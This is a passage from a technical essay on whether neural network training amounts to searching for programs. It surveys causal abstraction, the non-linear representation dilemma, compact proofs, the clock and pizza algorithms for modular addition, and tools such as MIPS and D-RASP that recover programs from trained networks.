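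Even this trick fails for a large language model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Its training text has more than 15 trillion tokens, so it would take up more space than the weights even at one bit per token.

A better reason to expect simplicity is that some functions result from many more settings of the weights than others do. For example, a single unit with two binary inputs can output 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is positive, and 0 otherwise. Only two of the 16 functions from two bits to one bit ignore their inputs, yet the unit computes one of those two 54% of the time when its weights and bias are drawn at random between -1 and 1. So even before training, networks with random weights are disproportionately likely to compute some very simple functions.

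The same unit never computes XOR, although `a != b` is a very short program. A function that is simple for a network need not be simple to program, so a bias towards simple functions is not automatically a bias towards short programs. In the discussion under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, its author agrees that the relation between weights and functions strongly favours simple functions, but has doubts about the theory in a prominent paper on the subject.

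In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on correctly labelled pictures, and it did well on new ones. They then trained the same design on pictures with random labels. It learned nearly all of those labels too, though it couldn't predict the labels of new pictures. The network was therefore able to memorize the correct labels as well, but it also learned something from them that applied to new pictures. According to the essay, it found a simple program when one existed and built something like a lookup table when none did.

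However, a method that stores every training picture and gives a new picture the label of the most similar one would show the same pattern. It would reproduce both sets of training labels perfectly, but do better than chance on new pictures only with the real labels. So the experiment shows that networks use some regularity in real data, but not that they use an algorithm to do so.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

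The essay's hypothesis is that training a neural network amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. It predicts by weighting every program that fits the observations so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out exactly, and even the approximations take exponential time. If the hypothesis is right, gradient descent achieves something similar with a reasonable amount of computation.

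The author uses "program" to mean a solution that combines simple pieces, each of which depends on only a few inputs. Any network's code trivially fits this definition, so the claim has to be about what training adds. The author compares the architecture to a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer can configure into many different circuits. The weights correspond to the configuration, and a network with billions of them might still contain a fairly small circuit.

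The most direct support comes from small networks in which researchers have found recognizable algorithms. The author admits that such clean and complete results are very rare, but doesn't accept that the messiness of other networks counts against the hypothesis. Someone who studied a game console's processor one transistor at a time would also see a mess, even though the processor runs programs. That is a fair point about the tools, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any readable algorithm counts as support and a failure to find one may only mean that researchers looked at the wrong level.

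Gradient descent cannot feasibly learn some short programs. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that no fast method can distinguish from random ones. A large enough network can represent such a function exactly. But if gradient descent could learn the function from examples in a reasonable time, it would provide a fast way to distinguish those outputs from random ones, which would break the cryptography. Solomonoff induction would find the function from fairly few examples, because it has unlimited time. The author gives this example and concludes that gradient descent must prefer different programs from Solomonoff induction.

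Readers of the essay raised further difficulties. One pointed to an extension of XOR in which the output is 1 if an odd number of k relevant inputs are 1, and the network must find those k among n inputs. Training time grows roughly as n^k, so with 50 inputs, each additional relevant input makes training about 50 times longer but adds only one term to the program. Another reader noted that architecture and training on altered copies of the data affect how well networks generalize, which a preference for short programs alone doesn't explain.

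The same reader asked whether the hypothesis is really about simple functions, since a lookup table and a clever algorithm for the same function generalize equally well. The author replied that gradient descent affects them differently. Two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still change differently with further training. A theory of learning therefore needs something between the weights and the function, which the author calls the effective program.

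Nobody has defined this effective program precisely, and the two networks for XOR show why it is difficult. The summing network is `relu(a+b) - 2*relu(a+b-1)` and the distance network is `relu(a-b) + relu(b-a)`. Since they have the same shape, we can change every weight of the first gradually into the matching weight of the second. Halfway, the network is

`relu(a) - 0.5*relu(b-0.5)`

The network gives 0, -0.25, 1 and 0.75 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). It no longer solves XOR, and there is no obvious point during the change in weights at which it stopped adding the inputs or began measuring the distance between them. Programs are discrete, but a network's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights. A formal version of the hypothesis has to specify which regions of the weight space correspond to which programs, or replace sharp regions with something better.

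It also has to explain how gradient descent would find a short program. Gradient descent uses only how the error changes near the current weights, and the error includes no term for program length. The author hopes to find an explanation in directions along which the weights can change without affecting the output. For example, if a unit never switches on, the weights leading out of it can take any value, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, shows that such directions favour simpler solutions in Bayesian learning, which considers all possible settings of the weights together. Its classical results do not cover gradient descent, which follows a single path.

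## When a symbolic description of a network counts as correct

Testing the hypothesis that training finds programs requires a way to tell which program a trained network has found. The most developed test is causal abstraction, which makes matching changes to a program and a network and compares the effects, as in the XOR example. The main difficulty is deciding which matches to allow, because without restrictions almost any program for the task passes.

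### Swapping one value between two inputs

Psychologists test abstract reasoning in children and animals by showing them two pairs of objects and asking whether the relation within each pair is the same. Two squares and two stars count as a "yes". So do a square and a circle next to a star and a moon, since both pairs differ. In symbols, the question is whether (a = b) is the same as (c = d), and the obvious program is

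```
left = (a == b)
right = (c == d)
answer = (left == right)
```

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that solves this task when every input is 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer uses the units of the XOR distance network, `relu(a-b)` and `relu(b-a)`, to get the distance p between a and b, and does the same for the distance q between c and d. The later layers compute

`relu(|p - q| - 0.99*(p + q))`

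and the answer is "yes" if the result is 0. If exactly one pair differs, the result is 0.01, which means "no".

To test whether the network follows the program, we run both on two inputs, a base and a source, and then rerun the base with one value copied from the source. Suppose the base is (0,0,1,1), the source is (0,1,1,1), and we copy `left`. In the program, `left` is now false and `right` is still true, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the network, we copy the activations of the two units that compare a and b. This makes p equal to 1 while q stays at 0, and the network's answer also changes to "no".

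Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores a match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that have the same effect on the network as on the program. The small network scores 100% on binary inputs. It would score lower if we matched `left` to `relu(a-b)` alone. For example, with (0,1,1,1) as the base and (0,0,1,1) as the source, that unit is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still outputs "no", while the program switches to "yes".

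### Looking for variables between the units

Trained networks seldom give a variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

```
h1 = 0.94*a - 0.34*b
h2 = 0.34*a + 0.94*b
```

The network outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four binary inputs. Suppose we take h1 to stand for a, and copy its value from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,1). A program would now have two 1s and output "yes", but the network adds 0.60 and 0.94, gets 1.54 and outputs "no". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly a and b, and the network's output matches the program's after every swap.

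Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible produce the output the symbolic algorithm predicts. In a network trained on the equality task, it found a rotation that scored 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that the network truly implements the symbolic algorithm.

They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search again got a perfect score, finding activations that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second". This score was weaker evidence than the earlier one because the activations recorded which two words were present. Copying them into another example carries over both words, and therefore whether the first entails the second, so the swap would work even if the network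 had not yet worked out the entailment.

### How to match any algorithm to any network

A rotation is only one kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction allows others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, some map perfectly matches any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

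- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on a layer's activations uniquely identifying the input. A complex enough map can therefore recover the input from the activations, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and put that value in one coordinate and the input's identity in another. After a swap, the first coordinate holds the value from the source input, while the second still identifies the base input. The map must then be inverted to turn this combination back into activations, and it can be constructed so that those activations produce the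 algorithm's answer. Since there are only countably many combinations, each can have its own activations, which keeps the map reversible. The network supplies distinct activations for each input and a way to produce each output, but the map computes the algorithm's variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a circuit in which we can work this out by hand. It computes `left`, then the answer in a single step from all four inputs, without comparing c and d separately. But the answer is "yes" exactly when `left` and `right` agree, so we can define `right` as "`left` equals the answer". With this definition, the circuit matches the three-line program. However, to make `left` false without affecting `right`, we have to set one value and also replace the rule for the answer with one that checks whether c and d differ, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to changing a variable in it.

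The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. On the equality task, rotations scored much worse in a small network's third layer than in its earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network kept its comparisons. A more complex, non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. With the most complex maps, even networks with random weights scored over 80%.

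They then tested language models from the Pythia family on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size, whose weights were all random.

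These untrained models don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they can't do the task. They produce the right name after a swap but not without one, so the map must be supplying the ability. One algorithm, which copies *a* into a variable and computes the answer from there, scored only about 50% on the equality task with every map, apparently because the maps were still too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but that difficulty arose only with this algorithm.

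Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow every map, the test can no longer distinguish a network that implements an algorithm from one that doesn't. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers had encountered a similar problem with physical objects. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object goes through the steps of every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains how this works for a rock. Suppose the automaton goes through the states Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2, Q3. The rock is always changing slightly and never repeats a state, so we can label six of its successive states S1 to S6. If we count S1 and S4 as Q1, S2 and S5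 as Q2, and S3 and S6 as Q3, the rock has gone through the automaton's steps. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) reports that John Searle held a similar view about programs, that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description.

The usual reply is that these labels cover only what happened to the rock, whereas a computation also includes what would have happened with other inputs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of multiplication, where the match between an object's behaviour and the arithmetic must hold repeatedly for every pair of numbers, not just once for 3 × 3 = 9. David Chalmers added that each component of a computation's states must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do.

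Causal abstraction is a precise version of Chalmers's reply, and the theorem shows that this reply alone is not enough. The matches in the theorem hold for every input and every swap, and they let us change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. It removes the distinction between different ways of solving the same task, though it doesn't apply to rocks, which don't solve the task. If every correct algorithm matches every successful network, it is trivial that networks and programs converge.

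### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence suggests they suit language models. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences about the mango, its score with a linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy, while its score with the most complex map was nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify the intuition.

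Linear maps can miss variables that some networks store non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

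Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, which *Parasite Features* calls parasites. In a simplified version of its main example, a number g in a network is -1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. Another number, n, makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is -1 for both.

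We can describe the same state with two new coordinates, g and n - 2g. For "the man", these are -1 and 1. If we copy the first coordinate from "the woman", g becomes 1. The second coordinate stays at 1, so n must be 3, and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the network never connects the two. *Parasite Features* reports such a map in a real language model with a billion weights.

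The rule about verbs is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible variable. Researchers had suggested that language models adding two-digit numbers might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. However, deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, but the result strongly suggests that the model doesn't normally use these dimensions to carry.

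Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. This fits the observation that simpler maps are enough once a network has learned the task. But researchers have to decide how much accuracy a map must gain to justify added complexity. They faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and according to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled it.

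Testing on unfamiliar inputs avoids that choice. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear maps worked on new examples similar to the training ones, but scored low when the names used in testing differed from those used in training. A map that has only memorized its training examples should fail this test. But a failure is harder to interpret if the network itself processes the new names differently, and success with new names doesn't guarantee success with new kinds of sentence.

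Geiger, Harding and Icard base their proposal on generalization. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some permitted map matches the network to the algorithm, even if this makes implementation easy. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with untried inputs, after further training, and on tasks whose boundaries are vague.

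For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces might have learned the three-line program. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. A network must convert the new inputs into the variables it already uses to pass such a test, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would still compare prices correctly when the currency changed.

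This makes the question testable, but it means giving up on a single definition of correctness. The acceptable maps may depend on the network, the task and what the researcher wants to predict.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test that needs no such map. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

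Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that attention favours larger numbers and the network copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Close cases such as 50, 49, 49 and 49 are the hard ones, because the largest number gets only a little over half the attention.

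| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Analyse the attention, copying and direct paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof in the middle row avoids most of the checking because, if one of these transformers is right about certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the inputs that mix them. The shortest proof also relies on attention depending mainly on a number's size. This is only approximately true, so the proof gives a weaker guarantee.

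A contrived map doesn't help here, because the proof is about the answers the network gives when nothing is swapped. An untrained network that can't do the task can't get a good guarantee either. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure both accuracy and simplicity, but researchers still have to decide how to weigh the two, for example whether the table's 95.3% with 34 million operations is better than its 70.2% with 2 million.

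The test can also be too strict. A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the errors were small. But the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a program could describe a large network very well without yielding a useful guarantee.

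Later work has had most success with small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of a list. Proofs based on its explanation gave useful accuracy guarantees for most of the trained networks. In one example, such a proof guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%. Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps could not have distinguished the two explanations in this way.

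For language models, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to replace handwritten proofs with an automatic procedure. The procedure uses a crosscoder, which describes the activations of many layers as combinations of shared features. It gives useful bounds for single layers of a story-writing model with 33 million weights, but not for the whole model. The proof treats each unit as if it responded to one dominant feature, but on average that feature accounts for only 30% of the unit's input from all features. An extra penalty in the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations.

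Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple layered networks, and predicts their average error with less computation than running them on sample inputs. But these networks have random weights, so the method has not yet been shown to handle algorithms that a network has learned.

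### What a 90% match leaves open

Most descriptions of large networks come without proof and with a score below 100%, such as the 90.3% success rate of McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS. Such an average doesn't show where the failures are. One program might fail on a random tenth of all swaps, while another works perfectly for short numbers but fails on every number with more than three digits. If a tenth of the test cases contain these longer numbers, both programs score 90%, but the second is useless for predicting how the network handles them.

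The missing 10% also has two possible meanings. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the equality program except for one pair of different inputs, which it treats as equal. We could say that the network follows the program but makes a mistake on this pair, or we could write a longer program that includes the exception and matches the network perfectly. They see reasons to prefer the simpler program, for instance if the network would correct the exception with further learning. But the longer program predicts the network's present behaviour better, and someone who wants to know when the network will fail needs the exception.

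Even a score of 100% applies only to the range of inputs tested. For example, the XOR networks agreed with `a != b` on binary inputs but not on all fractions.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, found a gap like this in trained networks. They used pictures of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit, so a network could rely on either colour or shape. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers then edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the correct shape labels on 26% of the edits, as often as labels based on colour alone would have. The researchers also proved that no amount of extra data of the original kind can show which description is right if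 it never includes cases where the descriptions differ.

They solve this by choosing the tests deliberately. They start with a list of candidate descriptions, make an edit for which the candidates predict different results, and discard those that are wrong. If the true description was on the list, then once no edit within a set limit can separate the remaining candidates, they all correctly predict the network's response to every such edit. This took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. But if the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

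## Programs recovered from small trained networks

Researchers have come closest to recovering a whole program from a network's trained weights when the network does one small job. The correct answer is known for every input, and a patient researcher can study all of the weights. The best-known example is a network that adds numbers.

### Addition by rotation

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3, because the numbers start again after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of sum with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer soon got these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes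 through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The small transformers that learned division modulo 97 showed a similar delay.

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the transformer adds numbers by rotating around circles. The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Put 0 at an angle of 0° and move 30° around the circle for each hour. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle:

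| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | -0.87 |
| 5 | 150° | -0.87 | 0.5 |

Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

```
cos(x+y) = cos(x)*cos(y) - sin(x)*sin(y) = -0.43 + 0.43 = 0
sin(x+y) = sin(x)*cos(y) + cos(x)*sin(y) =  0.75 + 0.25 = 1
```

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. The two angles add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so wrapping around takes no extra step. Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The number 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, opposite it, scores -1.

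With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The transformer widens the margin by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Counting up by one moves you 14 places around one circle, and 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around the others. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

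The weights support this account. Nanda and colleagues broke the input vectors down into waves of different frequencies and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights from the hidden units to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

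They then tested the account with causal interventions. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores greatly increased its error, while deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and replacing their activations with a short formula of sines and cosines did not change accuracy.

The lower error means the rotation algorithm is a slightly cleaner version of what the network does, not an exact copy. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that clean vectors helped a separate decoder, but the language model itself did not improve. Here the network did improve, although it was already right almost every time and mainly became more confident.

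Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. For about 1,400 passes, it only memorized the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to use the rotation algorithm for those pairs, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which keeps weights small, removed the memorized answers. The network therefore contained both a lookup table and a rule for thousands of passes, and the change from one to the other was gradual.

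### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the "clock" and checked whether other networks learn it too. The clock has to multiply activations from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The researchers trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always weighted every token equally. The second transformer could only add the vectors for its two inputs before passing them to the hidden units. It still learned modular addition, using an algorithm they named the "pizza".

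The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (-0.18, -0.18). For 1 and 2, which also sum to 3, it is (0.68, 0.68). Both points lie on the same diagonal line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that sums to 3. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, since `|z| = relu(z) + relu(-z)`. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version calculates

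```
|x| - |y|                 =  0.18 - 0.18   =  0
(|x+y| - |x-y|) / sqrt(2) = (0.37 - 0) / 1.41 = 0.26
```

The point (0, 0.26) is again in the direction of 90°, so the answer is 3. For 1 and 2, the same calculation gives (0, 0.97). The direction is the same but the signal is almost four times as strong, because 1 and 2 are close together on the circle.

If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, there is no signal. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the sums are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. As this predicts, when Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, it failed for particular distances between the inputs and got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't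 be opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention partly fixed. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly abruptly from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention for this change to occur. All the networks in this comparison got every test sum right, so it was impossible to tell from their answers alone which algorithm they used.

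Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that got every test sum right, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. With two, three or four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. The study used a strict threshold for a circle, and many of its transformers had partly fixed attention, so these percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary transformers form circles.

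Other studies find circles more consistently. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Circles also appear outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of wave-based algorithm in a recurrent network, and confirms by changing the weights that the network depends on the algorithm's frequencies.

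### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

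This exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the numbers nearest to 37 on one circle are 21, 29, 45 and 53. On another they are 8, 66, 79 and 108. A hidden unit that follows the first circle responds to 37 and its neighbours there. A unit that follows the second responds to 37 and a different set of neighbours, so the two units' combined response is strongest for 37.

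McCracken and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this slow growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simple layered networks, for both prime and non-prime moduli.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The signals entering its hidden units formed the same filled disc of midpoints as in a pizza network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

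Deleting frequencies from the output could not have revealed this, because both algorithms end with the same waves. They differ in how they produce those waves and in whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured a strong dependence in their pizza network and a much weaker one in their clock network. Saying that both networks use one algorithm treats that difference as a detail, much as a coarse description of Euclid's algorithm covers both repeated subtraction and division with remainder. Researchers had all the weights of these networks and fully understood the task, yet they still disagreed about the middle of the computation almost three years after the first analysis.

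They agree much more about the overall method, which is short enough to write as a formula. For each possible answer c, the network approximately calculates

`score(c) = sum over k of cos(2π * k * (a + b - c) / 113)`

where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and then picks the c with the highest score. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder. Although the formula for the score contains `a + b`, the network never represents 150 as a number or subtracts 113 from it. It only combines cosines and sines.

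Training found a method that a person can state and check, though a programmer would not choose it. This result counts against the idea that learned weights are inherently unreadable. It gives less support to the implementation view, because the intermediate quantities are continuous and none of them corresponds to a step in the ordinary program.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work, so researchers have tried to automate the recovery of programs. Recurrent networks are a natural place to start, because they carry all their memory from one step to the next in a single vector. In 1992 C. Lee Giles and colleagues trained such networks to recognize simple artificial languages. They divided the space of hidden activations into regions and treated each region as one state of a finite automaton. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran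 Yahav built automata by testing a network on selected strings and refining the automaton whenever the two gave different results.

A list of states and transitions can be long and hard to understand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, therefore went a step further and turned the automaton into Python code. Their method, MIPS, has four stages:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
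2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour unchanged.
3. Group the hidden activations into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how the labels change with each input, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the table.

One task was to add two binary numbers, given one digit at a time from the right. The network's hidden activations formed four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The core of that program is

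```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `b` is the digit carried from the previous step, and `^` is XOR. The bit `a` is the next digit of the answer. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program takes three steps:

| c, d | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

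The answer digits, read from right to left, are 100, which is 4. This is school addition done in binary, and a programmer might well write it the same way. The transformers that learned modular addition received each number as a single token, so they had no digits to carry. Whether training finds a familiar algorithm depends partly on how the input is encoded.

The form of the recovered program also depends on the second stage. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has received, MIPS without this stage produced five variables with starting values such as 198 and -11, and updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program recovered from the same network stored each of the last five numbers in its own variable and added them up. A network's weights can therefore look meaningless even if its computation is simple, because the network stores familiar quantities in awkward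 combinations.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned with 100% accuracy, so in the other 30 MIPS failed to recover a program from a network that had learned the task. They describe two main causes. Sometimes the clusters were noisy and a few entries in the table were wrong. In one such task, a person could still work out the rule from the table, but the automatic search could not. In other tasks, such as finding the more common of two symbols, the network used continuous quantities instead of a limited set of states. Michaud and colleagues reported that many attempts failed only narrowly, and they expected better training and clustering to help.

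### Running the program instead of the network

In 2023 Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind MIPS, proposed the larger goal of building AI systems that provably meet human requirements. A network would learn how to do a task, automated tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and a computer would check a proof that the code meets its specification. People would then run the code instead of the network.

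In a small example, Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify that the binary adder correctly adds any two binary numbers. No amount of testing could establish this for the original network. The proposal also avoids much of the difficulty with faithfulness, because a program that replaces a network only has to be correct. It doesn't have to take the same steps and make the same mistakes as the network, as a program that explains it would.

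Proving a program correct requires a precise definition of "correct". Addition has one, but nobody has a formal specification for a fair summary of a letter or a good answer to a medical question. A proof also covers only the code and the assumptions about the world in which it runs. A robot's program could be provably correct and still cause an accident if the floor is more slippery than the proof assumes.

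The replacement program would also have to perform the network's entire task. The largest recurrent network in the MIPS experiments passed only 81 numbers from one step to the next. A Python program extracted from a language model would not be much easier to verify than the weights if it were nearly as long. The proposal therefore relies on short programs existing for the parts of a system that matter for safety, and on researchers being able to find them.

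### Rewriting a transformer as a program

MIPS was built for recurrent networks. Earlier attempts to recover programs from transformers mostly used special designs, or networks that the Tracr compiler had made from programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used small, standard transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote the entire transformer as a program, then removed every unnecessary part.

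The programs are in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP with four main operations:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `select` | Scores how relevant each earlier position is |
| `aggregate` | Turns the scores into proportions and blends a variable from those positions |
| `element_wise_op` | Applies a function separately at each position |
| `project` | Turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs |

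`select` and `aggregate` together correspond to attention, and `element_wise_op` corresponds to the hidden units. Every program starts with the variables `token`, which holds the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which holds the position itself.

A transformer adds the results of all its steps into one vector per token, which makes the individual contributions hard to tell apart. D-RASP gives each contribution its own variable, based on the route it took to that point in the network. For example, a variable might contain the tokens as blended by the first layer's attention and then by the second layer's. Its entries then correspond to symbols or positions, which a person can read. Merrill and Sabharwal's translation instead describes individual dimensions of the network's vectors, which often mean nothing by themselves.

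Keeping the routes separate makes the program very long. One transformer has four layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention steps that run in parallel. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 2,000 after the third layer. Each head in the last layer can compare any of these variables with any other, so that layer takes up 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million, of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

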